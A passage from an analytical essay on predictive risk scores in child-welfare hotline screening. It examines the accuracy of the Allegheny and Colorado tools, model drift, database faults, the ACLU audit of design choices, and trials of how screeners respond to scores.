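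On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. These averages describe models that flagged very few children. Suppose the outcome occurs for 50 children in 1,000. A model that misses four out of five finds 10 of them, and if four in ten of its flags are correct, it raises only 25 flags. Fifteen of those flags are wrong, a false positive rate of under 2 percent, compared with 16 percent for the AFST's high-risk rule. The flagged children are eight times as likely as the average child to have the outcome. With a lower threshold for flagging, the English models would have missed fewer children and raised more false alarms.

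The AFST would have failed the same test. Only about 55 percent of the child-referrals in its top five percent led to a removal, and the share is lower further down the ranking, so its average precision must be below 0.65. The two projects received different verdicts partly because they were held to different standards. But the English models were also weaker at ranking, since only ten of the 24 had an AUC above 0.65.

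The researchers discounted even those ten, arguing that a model can achieve a good AUC through the "easy win" of recognising the many children who are not at risk. This criticism applies more clearly to overall accuracy than to the AUC, which does not rise just because an outcome is rare. But their practical concern was sound, because when the outcome is this rare, most flags can be wrong even if the AUC is good.

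Adding the text of social workers' reports improved some models and made others worse, although Michael Sanders, a co-author, had found that text helped a lot in an earlier study of one London borough. Sanders suggested that changes in staff and working methods alter how people write reports, so patterns in old text may not last. The researchers thought that adding more cases might improve just over half of the models, but that adding cases from further back in time probably would not help. They did not claim to have settled whether machine learning could ever work in children's social care.

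The models' error rates are easy to misquote. Rights for Children's campaign page *Bad decisions* states that the best model wrongly flagged three out of five children who did not need help, but three in five is the average share of flags that were wrong. That is very different from the share of children without the outcome who were wrongly flagged, which in the example above was 15 of 950, or fewer than 1 in 60.

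### How predictable is a child's future?

The English researchers compared their results with those of 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge and concluded that "it is very challenging to build models to predict outcomes well" in this field. The Challenge was a 2017 contest to find out how accurately anyone could predict children's lives. It used a survey of families with children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers visited or called when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Contestants received 12,942 pieces of information about each family from birth to age 9, along with the outcomes at age 15 for half of the 4,242 families. They had to predict those outcomes for families in the other half.

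There were six outcomes, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that the entries ranged from conventional statistics to various kinds of machine learning, and that all of them predicted poorly. The organisers measured success with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

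A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best result for school grades was 0.19. This means squared errors were 19 percent smaller than those from predicting the average grade for every child, so the typical error was only about 10 percent smaller. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) adds that complex models performed little better than minimal baselines, and that the sparse, noisy outcomes made it hard to model how often events occurred.

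R² can also be calculated for the AFST's high-risk rule. In the test data, 47.6 percent of flagged referrals led to a removal, compared with 12.9 percent of the others. If the rule assigns every referral the rate for its group, its R² is about 0.13. The full score would do somewhat better, because it distinguishes more than two levels of risk. The rule's R² is low even though the referrals it flagged were 3.7 times as likely as the rest to lead to a removal. A low R² is a strong argument against treating a score as a forecast for a particular child, but a weaker one against using it to rank referrals, because a ranking can be useful even when most of the variation in outcomes remains unexplained.

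Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, investigated why the Challenge's predictions were so poor. They divided the average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the information about a person, *f*(*X*) is the model's prediction, and *m*(*X*) is the true average outcome among everyone with the same information. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which exists because people with the same information have different outcomes. The second is learning error, which comes from the difference between the model's predictions and the true averages.

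For example, if 20 of 100 families with identical records have a child removed, the best possible prediction is 20 percent for each family, which gives an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If a model predicts 30 percent instead, the error is 0.17. A better algorithm could eliminate the extra 0.01, but reducing the error below 0.16 would require different information about the families.

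To find out where irreducible error comes from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the surveyed families, chosen to include many whose children's grades had been far from the best model's prediction. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. That term he had attended online school from the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. A survey at age 9 could not have recorded these events. A girl they call Lola did better than predicted, with help from an elderly neighbour and her grandparents that the survey had not measured. Another girl, Hennessey, had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option available and put her in the same category as children with much milder problems.

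These cases illustrate how errors can arise, but not how much each cause contributes. The researchers picked many of the families because the model had failed on them, and people can usually find an explanation once they know how things turned out. But child-protection hotlines face similar gaps, since no record can show that a father will relapse a month after the call.

"More data" can mean more cases or more variables, and the two affect error differently. More cases reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More variables can reduce irreducible error, but they make the true averages harder to learn unless the number of cases grows too. Allegheny's developers had more kinds of variable and Colorado's had more cases, and they reached about the same AUC. LASSO, random forest and XGBoost tied in Allegheny, which suggests that irreducible error is the larger problem there, though all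 three methods could also have had too few cases.

Lundberg and colleagues expected prediction to be easier when an earlier value of an outcome predicts the later one well, or when the time horizon is very short. Removal partly meets the first condition, because many families have earlier placements on record. A two-year horizon is shorter than the Challenge's six years but much longer than the single day that the researchers gave as an example.

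In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues published a much larger test on the same survey, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 variables, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the selected method did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including the child's height (R² of 0.62) and the household's income (0.53). Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child.

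The researchers also measured how much the complex methods improved on a regression using the single best variable. The median gain in R² was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was only 0.06. The gain for height at 15 was about 0.3, but a simple model with two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9, predicted it almost as well as the best of the complex methods.

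The results don't transfer directly to child protection. Cantrell and colleagues used data on 2,121 families, while Version 2 of the AFST had 32,224 child-referrals for training and the Colorado model had about half a million. Agencies also predict over shorter periods, and their developers can tailor a model to one outcome. These differences should make a hotline model more accurate than the typical model in the study. But the survey behind the study asked families about things that agencies rarely record. Cantrell and colleagues cite a Dutch project in which data from a small survey predicted births better than data from a huge government register, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Newer methods, such as models pretrained on many different tables of data, might also do better, but Cantrell and colleagues did not test them.

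Child-protection agencies could easily make the same comparison with a single variable. Allegheny's report on Version 2 compares LASSO only with other methods that could draw on all 451 variables, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the county would lose with a rule a screener could apply by hand, such as counting the family's referrals in the past year.

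## How stable are the scores over time and across design choices?

A family's AFST score can change even if nothing changes at home. The county may have replaced the model since the last referral, a database may have failed to return a record, or the developers may have chosen to include information they could equally well have left out. Many of the resulting score changes are small, but a single point can move a family from 17, where the screener decides freely, to 18, where the default is usually an investigation.

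### Which version is which?

The county has changed the model at least four times since August 2016, and published accounts number the versions differently.

| In use from | Main change | Name |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | First tool, with separate models for removal and re-referral | Version 1 |
| End of November 2018 | One LASSO model for removal | Version 2 |
| January 2019 | Update after a change in the available data | None |
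| July 2019 | Slightly different weights | "V3" in Rittenhouse and colleagues, probably "V2.1" in the ACLU audit |
| Between July 2021 and early 2023 | Recorded diagnoses among the inputs again | "V3" in the ACLU audit |

Rittenhouse and colleagues place the switch to Version 2 in November 2018, while the Allegheny County Department of Human Services places it in December. The department says Version 1 ran through November, so the switch probably came at the end of that month.

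The label "V3" refers to two different models. Rittenhouse and colleagues use it for a model that went live in July 2019, while the ACLU uses it for one that was not yet running in July 2021. Rittenhouse and colleagues' V3 is probably the ACLU's V2.1, unless the county made another change in between.

Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which summarizes a Stanford University study, dates "full implementation" to 27 October 2019. The county widened the low-risk protocol that month, so the date probably marks a change in the rules rather than a new model.

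The inputs have changed as well. The county added birth records in Version 2, but *Not magic* (Ho and Burke) reports that officials had told the Associated Press by March 2023 that they had removed them. Most of the behavioural-health fields disappeared from the model at the end of 2018, but the ACLU found that recorded diagnoses were back in it by 2023. The published list of 126 variables is therefore out of date, and the published AUC of 0.76 is for a model the county no longer uses. Allegheny County DHS says on its current web page that the tool is in use but gives no version number.

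A new version can also change which families fall under the high-risk protocol. Rittenhouse and colleagues ran the July 2019 model on referrals going back to 2013. They report that its scores were strongly correlated with those of the earlier versions, but note that a referral could score 18 to 20 on the new model even though the screener had seen a lower score at the time.

### How a fixed model goes out of date

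Drift is change over time in data, practice or population that makes a fixed model less accurate. The AFST is at risk of drift because its training data are old. In 2021, the county was still ranking new referrals against those from 2010 to 2014.

A model that predicts removal within two years can only be trained on referrals at least two years old, so some delay is unavoidable. Version 1's data were about as recent as they could be when it launched in August 2016. Version 2 launched more than two years later but used referrals from the same period. In principle, the developers could have added another two years of referrals without including any decision the tool had influenced.

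The clearest cases of drift came from changes in the source databases, which led the county to drop public-benefit records and most behavioural-health fields from Version 2. The developers had no information for converting the old diagnosis categories into the new ones. Such a mismatch makes a category's weight misleading. If a category once covered only severe depression and later included mild anxiety, the model would add as much to the score for mild anxiety as it had learned to add for severe depression.

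Changes in the agency's own practice can have the same effect. Version 2 counts how often the county recently opened a case for members of the family. The Stanford researchers compared January 2015 to July 2016 with October 2019 to March 2021 and found that the chance of the county opening a case after investigating a GPS referral fell by 20 percent. For CPS referrals, whose screening the AFST does not affect, it fell by 18.4 percent, so the evaluation attributes the decline mainly to other changes in county policy and practice. A family with the same problems would therefore tend to have fewer recent case openings on record in 2020 than in 2015. If case openings raise the score, as seems likely, that family would score lower.

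Pennsylvania's law has also changed. In 2014, just as the training data ended, an amendment widened the definition of child abuse and the list of people who must report it. In 2018, the state began to let counties keep abuse records in their own databases after the records were erased from the statewide one. Version 2 has a variable for whether a child has any earlier referral, which may now be positive for children whose records the county would once have erased.

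Removals have also become less common. Figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues imply that 6.3 percent of GPS referrals from 2010 to 2014 were followed by at least one removal within three months, compared with 4.7 percent from 2015 to 2019. The AFST may have contributed to this fall, since it was in use for most of the later period.

A drop like this can make the calibration worse without changing the AUC. Suppose removals became a quarter less common for every kind of family. The families would still rank in the same order, so the same children would score 20, but about 41 percent of them would be removed, down from 55 percent in the test data. The high-risk protocol would still cover the same families, even though their risk was lower than when the county chose the threshold.

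The county can correct this by refitting the model to newer referrals. But earlier scores influenced some of the decisions in those referrals, so refitting introduces the feedback problem that was absent from the old data.

### When the live data failed

Drift is usually gradual, but Version 1 also had a sudden fault. It calculated scores from live queries to the county's databases, and some of those queries wrongly returned zeros. A child with three earlier referrals, for example, could appear to have none. Because zero is also an ordinary value, the result did not look like an error.

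Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault to study how screeners respond to wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they compared the scores screeners saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with the scores the model gave when rerun on corrected records. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far too low, including removal scores more than 12 points below the correct value. Others were too high, perhaps because a false zero can also hide a fact that lowers the estimated risk.

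Some mismatches were not faults, because the recalculated score would also change if workers learned more about a case and listed a different person as the alleged perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes usually had less effect than the fault. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped to build the tool, say the fault affected a small fraction of referrals.

The study covers GPS referrals on which the screener had a real choice. It leaves out families with an open investigation and the 7.5 percent of referrals that the tool did not score.

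| Score on the screen | Correct score | Screened in |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk flag | All flagged referrals | 66% |
| High-risk flag | Too low for the flag | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | Same as displayed, or lower | About 30% |

Screeners therefore followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. When a referral should have had the high-risk flag, they screened it in about equally often whatever score they saw. They seem to have had good reasons, since among screened-in referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

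But screeners could have treated referrals with wrong scores differently without noticing the errors, because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the data system, where the records were still correct. A referral with a displayed score of 13 and a correct score of 18 had a worse history than one correctly scored 13, so a screener who ignored the number and read the file would have treated the two differently anyway. Screeners did use the tool to some extent, since their decisions moved closer to the scores after it arrived, but they had the most freedom to rely on other information in the middle of the scale.

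The results for wrongly flagged families are less reassuring, because screeners still screened in 57 percent of those referrals, compared with about 45 percent of all referrals in the study. Some of them probably had correct scores just below the line and would have had an above-average chance of an investigation anyway. However, the extended 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which relies on regression, also found a slight automation bias (a tendency to follow a recommendation despite available information that it is wrong) where a screen-out needed a supervisor's approval. Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and the default of screening in seems to have made the high ones harder to correct.

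These screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would check the records as carefully, but they cannot answer this with their data.

The correction also affected research on the tool. In April 2022, county staff sent Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues corrected Version 1 scores, a better way to identify individual children and new rules for which referrals to exclude. The researchers repeated their earlier work with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022). The number of children fell from 51,750 to 35,697, and the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the first analysis, decisions based on the score alone would have been accurate for 51.0 percent of children, against 46.5 percent for workers using the tool. In the second, the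 figures were 48.4 and 50.4 percent. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Because several things changed at once, the effect of the corrected scores alone is unknown.

### What monitoring would catch such a fault?

The most direct check is to calculate each score twice. Every night, the county could use separate queries to recalculate the previous day's scores from its data warehouse, then compare them with the scores screeners saw. De-Arteaga and colleagues made essentially this comparison retrospectively. The check works best if the software stores the inputs with each score, so that staff can tell a failed query from a legitimate change, such as a new alleged perpetrator.

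A second check is to count how many referrals have a zero, rather than a positive value, for each variable. Suppose the hotline receives 200 referrals a week, and 30 percent of them normally have a positive value for some variable, such as a parent's time in jail. An ordinary week would have about 60 positive values, and the count would rarely fall below 47 or rise above 73 by chance. If the query failed completely, the count would drop to zero and staff would know within days. If it failed for only one family in ten, the count would fall to about 54, which is within the normal range. But after six months, the total would be about 1,400 instead of 1,560, a gap far too large to be chance.

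Neither check would detect drift in the relationship between the records and removal. To detect it, the county has to compare predicted with actual removals at each score. The full comparison takes two years, but looking at removals within three months would give an earlier warning.

Screeners' overrides are a weak sign that scores are wrong. In the Version 1 data, screeners screened in 66 percent of all flagged referrals and 57 percent of the wrongly flagged ones, and it would take hundreds of cases to tell those rates apart. Showing screeners the values behind the score might help them spot a value that is wrongly zero, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that screeners might instead trust the summary and stop opening the original records.

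The developers wrote in the Version 2 report that quality checks and continuing maintenance were "critical" because the model draws on so many databases. County officials told Ho and Burke that they monitor the tool closely and update it over time.

### How much do single design choices matter?

Even with perfect data, the score depends on decisions that the developers could have made differently. The ACLU tested several of them in a 2023 audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit research organisation. The county supplied the weights of several versions of the model, nearly the same 2010–2014 data that the developers had used, and three months of live data from early 2021. Most of the analysis concerns the model in use in July 2021.

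Showing only the highest score in the household had a large effect. When the auditors scored children individually, the shares of Black and non-Black families were similar at most scores, though not at 1 or 20. Using the highest score raised scores for both groups, but more for Black households. Under the full high-risk rule, 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of non-Black households would have received the high-risk label. The auditors counted a household as Black if the records identified at least one person on the referral as Black.

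Part of the upward shift occurs because a household with more children is more likely to include a high-scoring child. If 15 percent of children scored 18 or more and siblings' scores were unrelated, 28 percent of two-child families and 39 percent of three-child families would include at least one such child. Siblings' scores are closely related, so the real increase is smaller. But household size does not explain the racial difference, because Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households of the same size. Among referrals with at least five individual records, the high-risk rule would have recommended screening in 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of non-Black households.

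The auditors then retrained the model without certain records. Their AUC was 0.739 with all the data and 0.737 without the juvenile-probation data. Removing the juvenile-probation data, the behavioural-health data and the "ever in" variables together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

Small changes in the data and procedure can affect the results more than dropping the probation records does. The auditors used almost the same referrals as the county and followed its method, but their starting figure was 0.739, compared with the county's published 0.760. That difference of 0.021 is about ten times the effect of dropping the records.

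Dropping the probation data changed the labels more than the AUC. Among families with a probation history, the share labelled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent, but most still received that label. Their scores must therefore have come largely from other records, such as earlier referrals or truancy allegations. This makes the probation data easier to give up, but dropping them would also help these families less than one might hope.

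A single variable can still change one family's score a great deal. For example, a behavioural-health history added zero to three points to otherwise identical records. The auditors found such matches in both the old data and the live data from 2021, but these individual examples do not show the average effect.

"Ever in" variables record whether a person has ever appeared in a database, such as the county jail's or the juvenile-probation system's. They never expire, so a mother who was on probation at 15 is still flagged at 40, while a variable that counts months on probation in the past year returns to zero. Among the referrals from 2010 to 2014, 65 percent of those involving Black households had an "ever in" flag for jail, compared with 40 percent of other referrals. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27 and 9 percent.

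Such variables can also cause drift. Unless the county deletes old entries, more adults have a mark with each additional year of records. Suppose two parents had the same history at the same ages, but one was 35 in 2012 and the other was 35 in 2021. An event early in their lives could predate the database for the first parent but appear in it for the second. The model would then score them differently only because the database had grown.

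The auditors found that removing these variables brought the AUC to 0.737, so the variables contribute little to the ranking. Removing them also narrowed the racial gap among the largest referrals only slightly, from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, so most of the gap has other sources.

### Why can equally accurate models flag different families?

The AUC is an average over pairs of children, so it shows only the net effect of a change. The test data contain roughly 2,500 children whom the agency removed and 11,000 whom it did not, which makes about 27.5 million pairs. A fall of 0.002 means the new model ranks about 55,000 fewer pairs correctly. That could happen because 55,000 pairs went from right to wrong, or because 500,000 did and 445,000 went from wrong to right.

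An invented example shows what this means for families. Two models each flag 24 of 100 referrals.

| | Referrals | Followed by a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both models | 16 | 9 |
| Flagged only by model A | 8 | 2 |
| Flagged only by model B | 8 | 2 |
| Flagged by neither | 68 | 8 |

Each model flags 24 referrals, including 11 of the 21 that ended in removal, so no standard measure of accuracy would favour either one. But the default for 16 of the 100 families depends on which model the county installed.

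Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which researchers call model multiplicity. This happens easily when many variables carry overlapping information. Consider two teenagers with the same true chance of removal, one with a probation record and the other with several truancy referrals. A model that includes probation data might score them 18 and 17. A model without those data would probably give more weight to truancy and could score them 17 and 18. It would be just as accurate, but the default investigation would move from the first teenager's family to the second's.

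Because the test data are limited in size, the 95 percent confidence interval for Version 2's AUC runs from 0.748 to 0.772. The test therefore gives little basis for choosing between models whose AUCs differ by a few thousandths.

The county's own comparison of methods contains evidence of multiplicity. The Version 2 report notes that the models "identify different families" as scoring above 17. It does not give the overlap, but its figures for the low-risk protocol, which recommends screening out, give a rough minimum for how often two models' recommendations would differ. LASSO would have applied the protocol to 41 referrals in every 1,000 and the random forest to 28, although their AUCs were almost the same. At least 13 referrals in every 1,000 would therefore have received a screen-out recommendation under LASSO but not under the random forest.

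The ACLU concludes that if accuracy is no basis for deciding whether to include probation records, including them is a policy choice. This is persuasive, and the county has already chosen LASSO on practical grounds over models that were about as accurate. When models are equally accurate, it could also favour variables that expire or that families can dispute.

A variable can still be useful even if dropping it leaves the AUC unchanged. Probation records concern a minority of families, and an average over all pairs can hide a real improvement for them. Testing this would require counting how many children the agency later removed from the families who lose the high-risk label when the records are dropped.

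### The audit's limits and the replies

The auditors had no training or live data for the model the county was using when they published, so their figures describe its predecessor. They think several of the same design decisions still shape the newer version. The 33 and 20 percent come from running the rule on old test data, not from counting families the tool flagged in practice, and screeners could have overridden some of those recommendations. The auditors also had no data on how many people lived in each household, so "household size" in their analysis means the number of children on the referral.

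The ACLU, an advocacy organisation, had criticised the child-welfare system before the audit, which is a reason to check its interpretation. But the AUC comparisons are easy to test, because anyone with the county's data can retrain the model. The auditors avoided claiming that any of their measures shows whether the tool is fair.

The audit team asked the county for comments in January and February 2023. According to the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, neither the county nor the tool's designers responded to the paper. When Ho and Burke raised the audit's criticisms with the county in March 2023, its spokesman, Mark Bertolet, did not answer their detailed questions. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein replied by email that their work is transparent and that they publish the fields each model uses. They added that the footnote about a "rather arbitrary"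 cut-off referred to work on Version 1 more than five years earlier.

The county has defended using the disputed records in general terms, arguing that the tool draws only on data that social workers can already see. It also told the Associated Press that disability-related data are "predictive of the outcomes", as reported in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). That claim does not contradict the audit, because a parent's treatment history can be associated with removal and still add almost nothing to the ranking once the model includes the family's earlier referrals, case openings and placements.

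## What changes when screeners are given a score?

A score can affect a family only by changing what screeners do. Grimon and Mills ran the strongest experiment so far, a randomised trial in a Colorado county. Teams with a score investigated no more families than teams without one, yet hospital visits for injuries among the children fell by an estimated 21 percent. These results together need explaining, particularly because in recordings from another Colorado county, screeners mostly dismissed scores that contradicted their own judgement.

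### How screeners talk about a score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied word-for-word transcripts of 41 recorded screening meetings in Douglas County, which covered 207 referrals. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. These teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and looked at the score only after settling on a decision. Referrals took 12 minutes on average.

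When the score agreed with the decision, the team noted this and moved on without questioning the tool. Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the workers, one of whom called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal, which would have given the 12 a concrete meaning, but nobody discussed it.

When a score conflicted with their decision, workers usually looked for a fault in the tool. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns on file. Another thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight. These are reasonable objections to a model that uses only past records. But some workers also misunderstood the model, expecting a parent's criminal record to raise the score although the tool did not use criminal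 records.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team that had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and reconsidered the child's cuts, which may have come from scratching. In the other, after seeing a score of 20, a team alerted colleagues who already had an open referral about the same child, so they would look into a new allegation of sexual abuse.

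Across the referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the score and the decision, but the sample is too small to rule one out. Their estimate is compatible with a ten-point higher score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half or raising them by nearly 80 percent. The procedure probably also mattered, since a team that has just agreed on a decision has to reverse it to follow a conflicting score. The workers were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were filming them.

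Workers' experience may affect how they use the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had screened referrals before the tool arrived. This fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' worry that people who have always worked with a score might check the records less carefully. But the senior workers were also far more likely than less experienced workers to screen in referrals with similar scores and characteristics, so they would have disagreed with low scores more often even if they trusted the tool just as much.

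Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that workers in Allegheny County disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to AP. In another study, Cheng and colleagues (2022) interviewed child-welfare workers about the scores. Eiermann and colleagues cite it as evidence that staff may accept the idea of scoring while regarding the tool as experimental and possibly flawed. The Douglas County transcripts also support this, and they don't depend on what workers remember or choose to tell an interviewer.

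### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

A much larger study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), examined a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a software limitation, the county could display scores at morning screening meetings but not at afternoon ones. If the morning and afternoon meetings were otherwise alike, any difference in their decisions would show the tool's effect.

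Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but not of high-risk ones. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. Workers may have learned the tool's patterns or come to disregard it, or the model may have become less accurate.

The evidence for even these small effects is weak. The study compares morning and afternoon decisions only from after the launch because, according to the paper's limitations section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible to separate the sessions before then. Any other difference between the sessions could therefore distort the result. The abstract describes the method as difference-in-differences, but that method would compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions, which would cancel out any lasting difference between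 the sessions.

The paper's tables also conflict. In one, morning teams screened in 48 percent of child-referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, but in the main regressions, which have a smaller sample, using the tool is associated with fewer screen-ins. The paper reports that the tool steered lower-risk families towards a less intrusive assessment. Yet in the regression with the most controls, families in the lowest risk category were 6 percentage points more likely to face a formal investigation when the team used the tool. The study's most dependable finding is probably that the county's screening rates showed no obvious break when the tool was introduced.

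### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills could make a much cleaner comparison because their trial randomized which families' scores were shown. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. When a household first appeared, software assigned it to the tool group, where the team could see the scores, or to the control group, where it could not. Families kept their assignment if someone reported them again. In both groups, teams could look up nearly all the underlying records, so the trial tested the effect of summarizing that information rather than adding to it.

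Teams wrote down a score in at least 73 percent of the decisions for which one was available. Grimon and Mills compared the whole tool group with the whole control group, whether or not the team had looked at the score. This keeps the comparison random but understates the effect of seeing a score.

The researchers then counted each child's visits to hospitals and emergency rooms anywhere in Colorado. They started 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. To build the harm index, they put six counts on a common scale and averaged them. For each count, they used:

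z = (child's visits − control-group average) ÷ control-group standard deviation

They rescaled the average in the same way, so a child with an index of 1 is one standard deviation above the control group's average.

| Outcome | Visits per 100 control children | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority visits | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
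| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injuries | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Harm index | – | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

Injury visits fell by about three per 100 children. The tool's effect on the harm index was about one-ninth as large as the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not.

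The improvement was concentrated in difficult cases. With the tool, the harm index was about 0.1 standard deviations lower when the team's notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, but no different when they contained none. The pattern was similar for discussions of 15 minutes or more and for children with a recent hospital visit.

### How could harm fall without more investigations?

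Teams screened in about 30 percent of children both with and without the tool, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often with it. In both groups, the chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score. Grimon and Mills point out that the current allegation, and the response the law requires, often matter more than the family's history. Many high-scoring families also had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little.

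Their explanation is that teams chose better among families with similar scores. Suppose two children both score 15. One has a long history and a new complaint that repeats an old one, while the other's mother has just started drinking again. A team that investigates the second case instead of the first does more good without changing the number of investigations or the average score of the families investigated.

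Two findings support this. Children whom the teams screened out had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower in the tool group than in the control group. Because the groups were formed at random, this suggests that teams with the tool left fewer endangered children without an investigation. Investigators also found an earlier injury on 6 percent of the investigated children in the control group and about 11 percent in the tool group. This second finding is more convincing because it doesn't rely on the hospital data behind the main result. It covers 1,065 of the roughly 1,400 children investigated.

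For this explanation to hold, however, the investigations must have prevented all the extra harm that the more endangered children faced. If teams had only swapped safer children for more endangered ones, harm would have fallen among the children screened out and risen by the same total among those investigated, leaving the overall average unchanged. Instead, the overall average fell by 0.05. About 70 percent of children were screened out, so the fall of 0.06 in their average accounts for 0.042 of that, and the rest came from the children investigated. The investigations may have prevented some of the extra harm, but preventing all of it seems unlikely. The margins of error are wide, and the true effect is probably smaller than the estimate.

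Grimon and Mills suggest that a score based on old records helped teams judge new allegations by sparing workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them focus on what had changed. The teams' notes offer some support for this. With the tool, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share with words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 percent.

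These are small shifts in word use. When the researchers used the notes' topics to predict whether a team had used the tool, the AUC was only about 0.55. The length of discussions did not change significantly. The trial also can't separate the effect of the score's information from the effect of being reminded to think about history, which any number on the screen might have done. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes an agency where caseworkers had to do extra work to repair the disruption that scoring tools caused.

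### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened to the control group if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest predicted risk. The trial didn't test this directly because state law requires some investigations whatever the score, so no group could be screened by score alone.

For children on whom the teams and this rule agreed, they used the actual hospital records. For children whom only the teams would investigate, they assumed that skipping the investigation did no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the rule would investigate, they had to assume a benefit:

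harm under the rule = max(y − R, H)

Here *y* is the child's actual harm index, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and *H* is the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. The researchers tried a range of values for *R*. When *R* was less than one standard deviation, children in the tool group did better than under the rule, even though the assumption favoured the algorithm. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the paper's conclusion that people with the tool "outperformed" the algorithm is too strong.

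A second estimate bears on whether the agency should have made investigation the default for the highest scores, as Allegheny does. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group but only 0.1 above in the tool group (p = 0.07 for the difference). A default would therefore have added fewer investigations of endangered children once teams could see the score. This is evidence against assuming that the score does little good when teams are free to depart from it, but it comes from the small group of children who scored 20 and were not investigated.

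### Disparities within the trial

Without the tool, harm was higher among Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and among girls. The estimated gaps were 55 to 82 percent smaller with the tool, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint test, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after finding that a software command had produced the wrong result.

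The tool may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. In the control group, Black children were 19 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. In the main regression, the gap among children with below-median scores was 43 points without the tool and 2 points with it. The researchers found no clear rise in harm among the low-scoring Black children whom teams stopped investigating.

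However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Siblings shared a decision, so 23 children may come from only about ten families. The change was not significant in the version of the analysis that the researchers had registered in advance.

The algorithm-only rule would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams in either group did. The researchers found no sign that those extra investigations would have reduced harm further. If they would not have, the workers' discretion spared some families needless investigations that would have resulted from the model's reliance on past records.

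### How strong is the result?

A p-value of 0.046 means that if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 22 such trials. The 95 percent confidence interval for the harm index runs from a fall of about 0.1 to almost zero. For injuries, it runs from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise.

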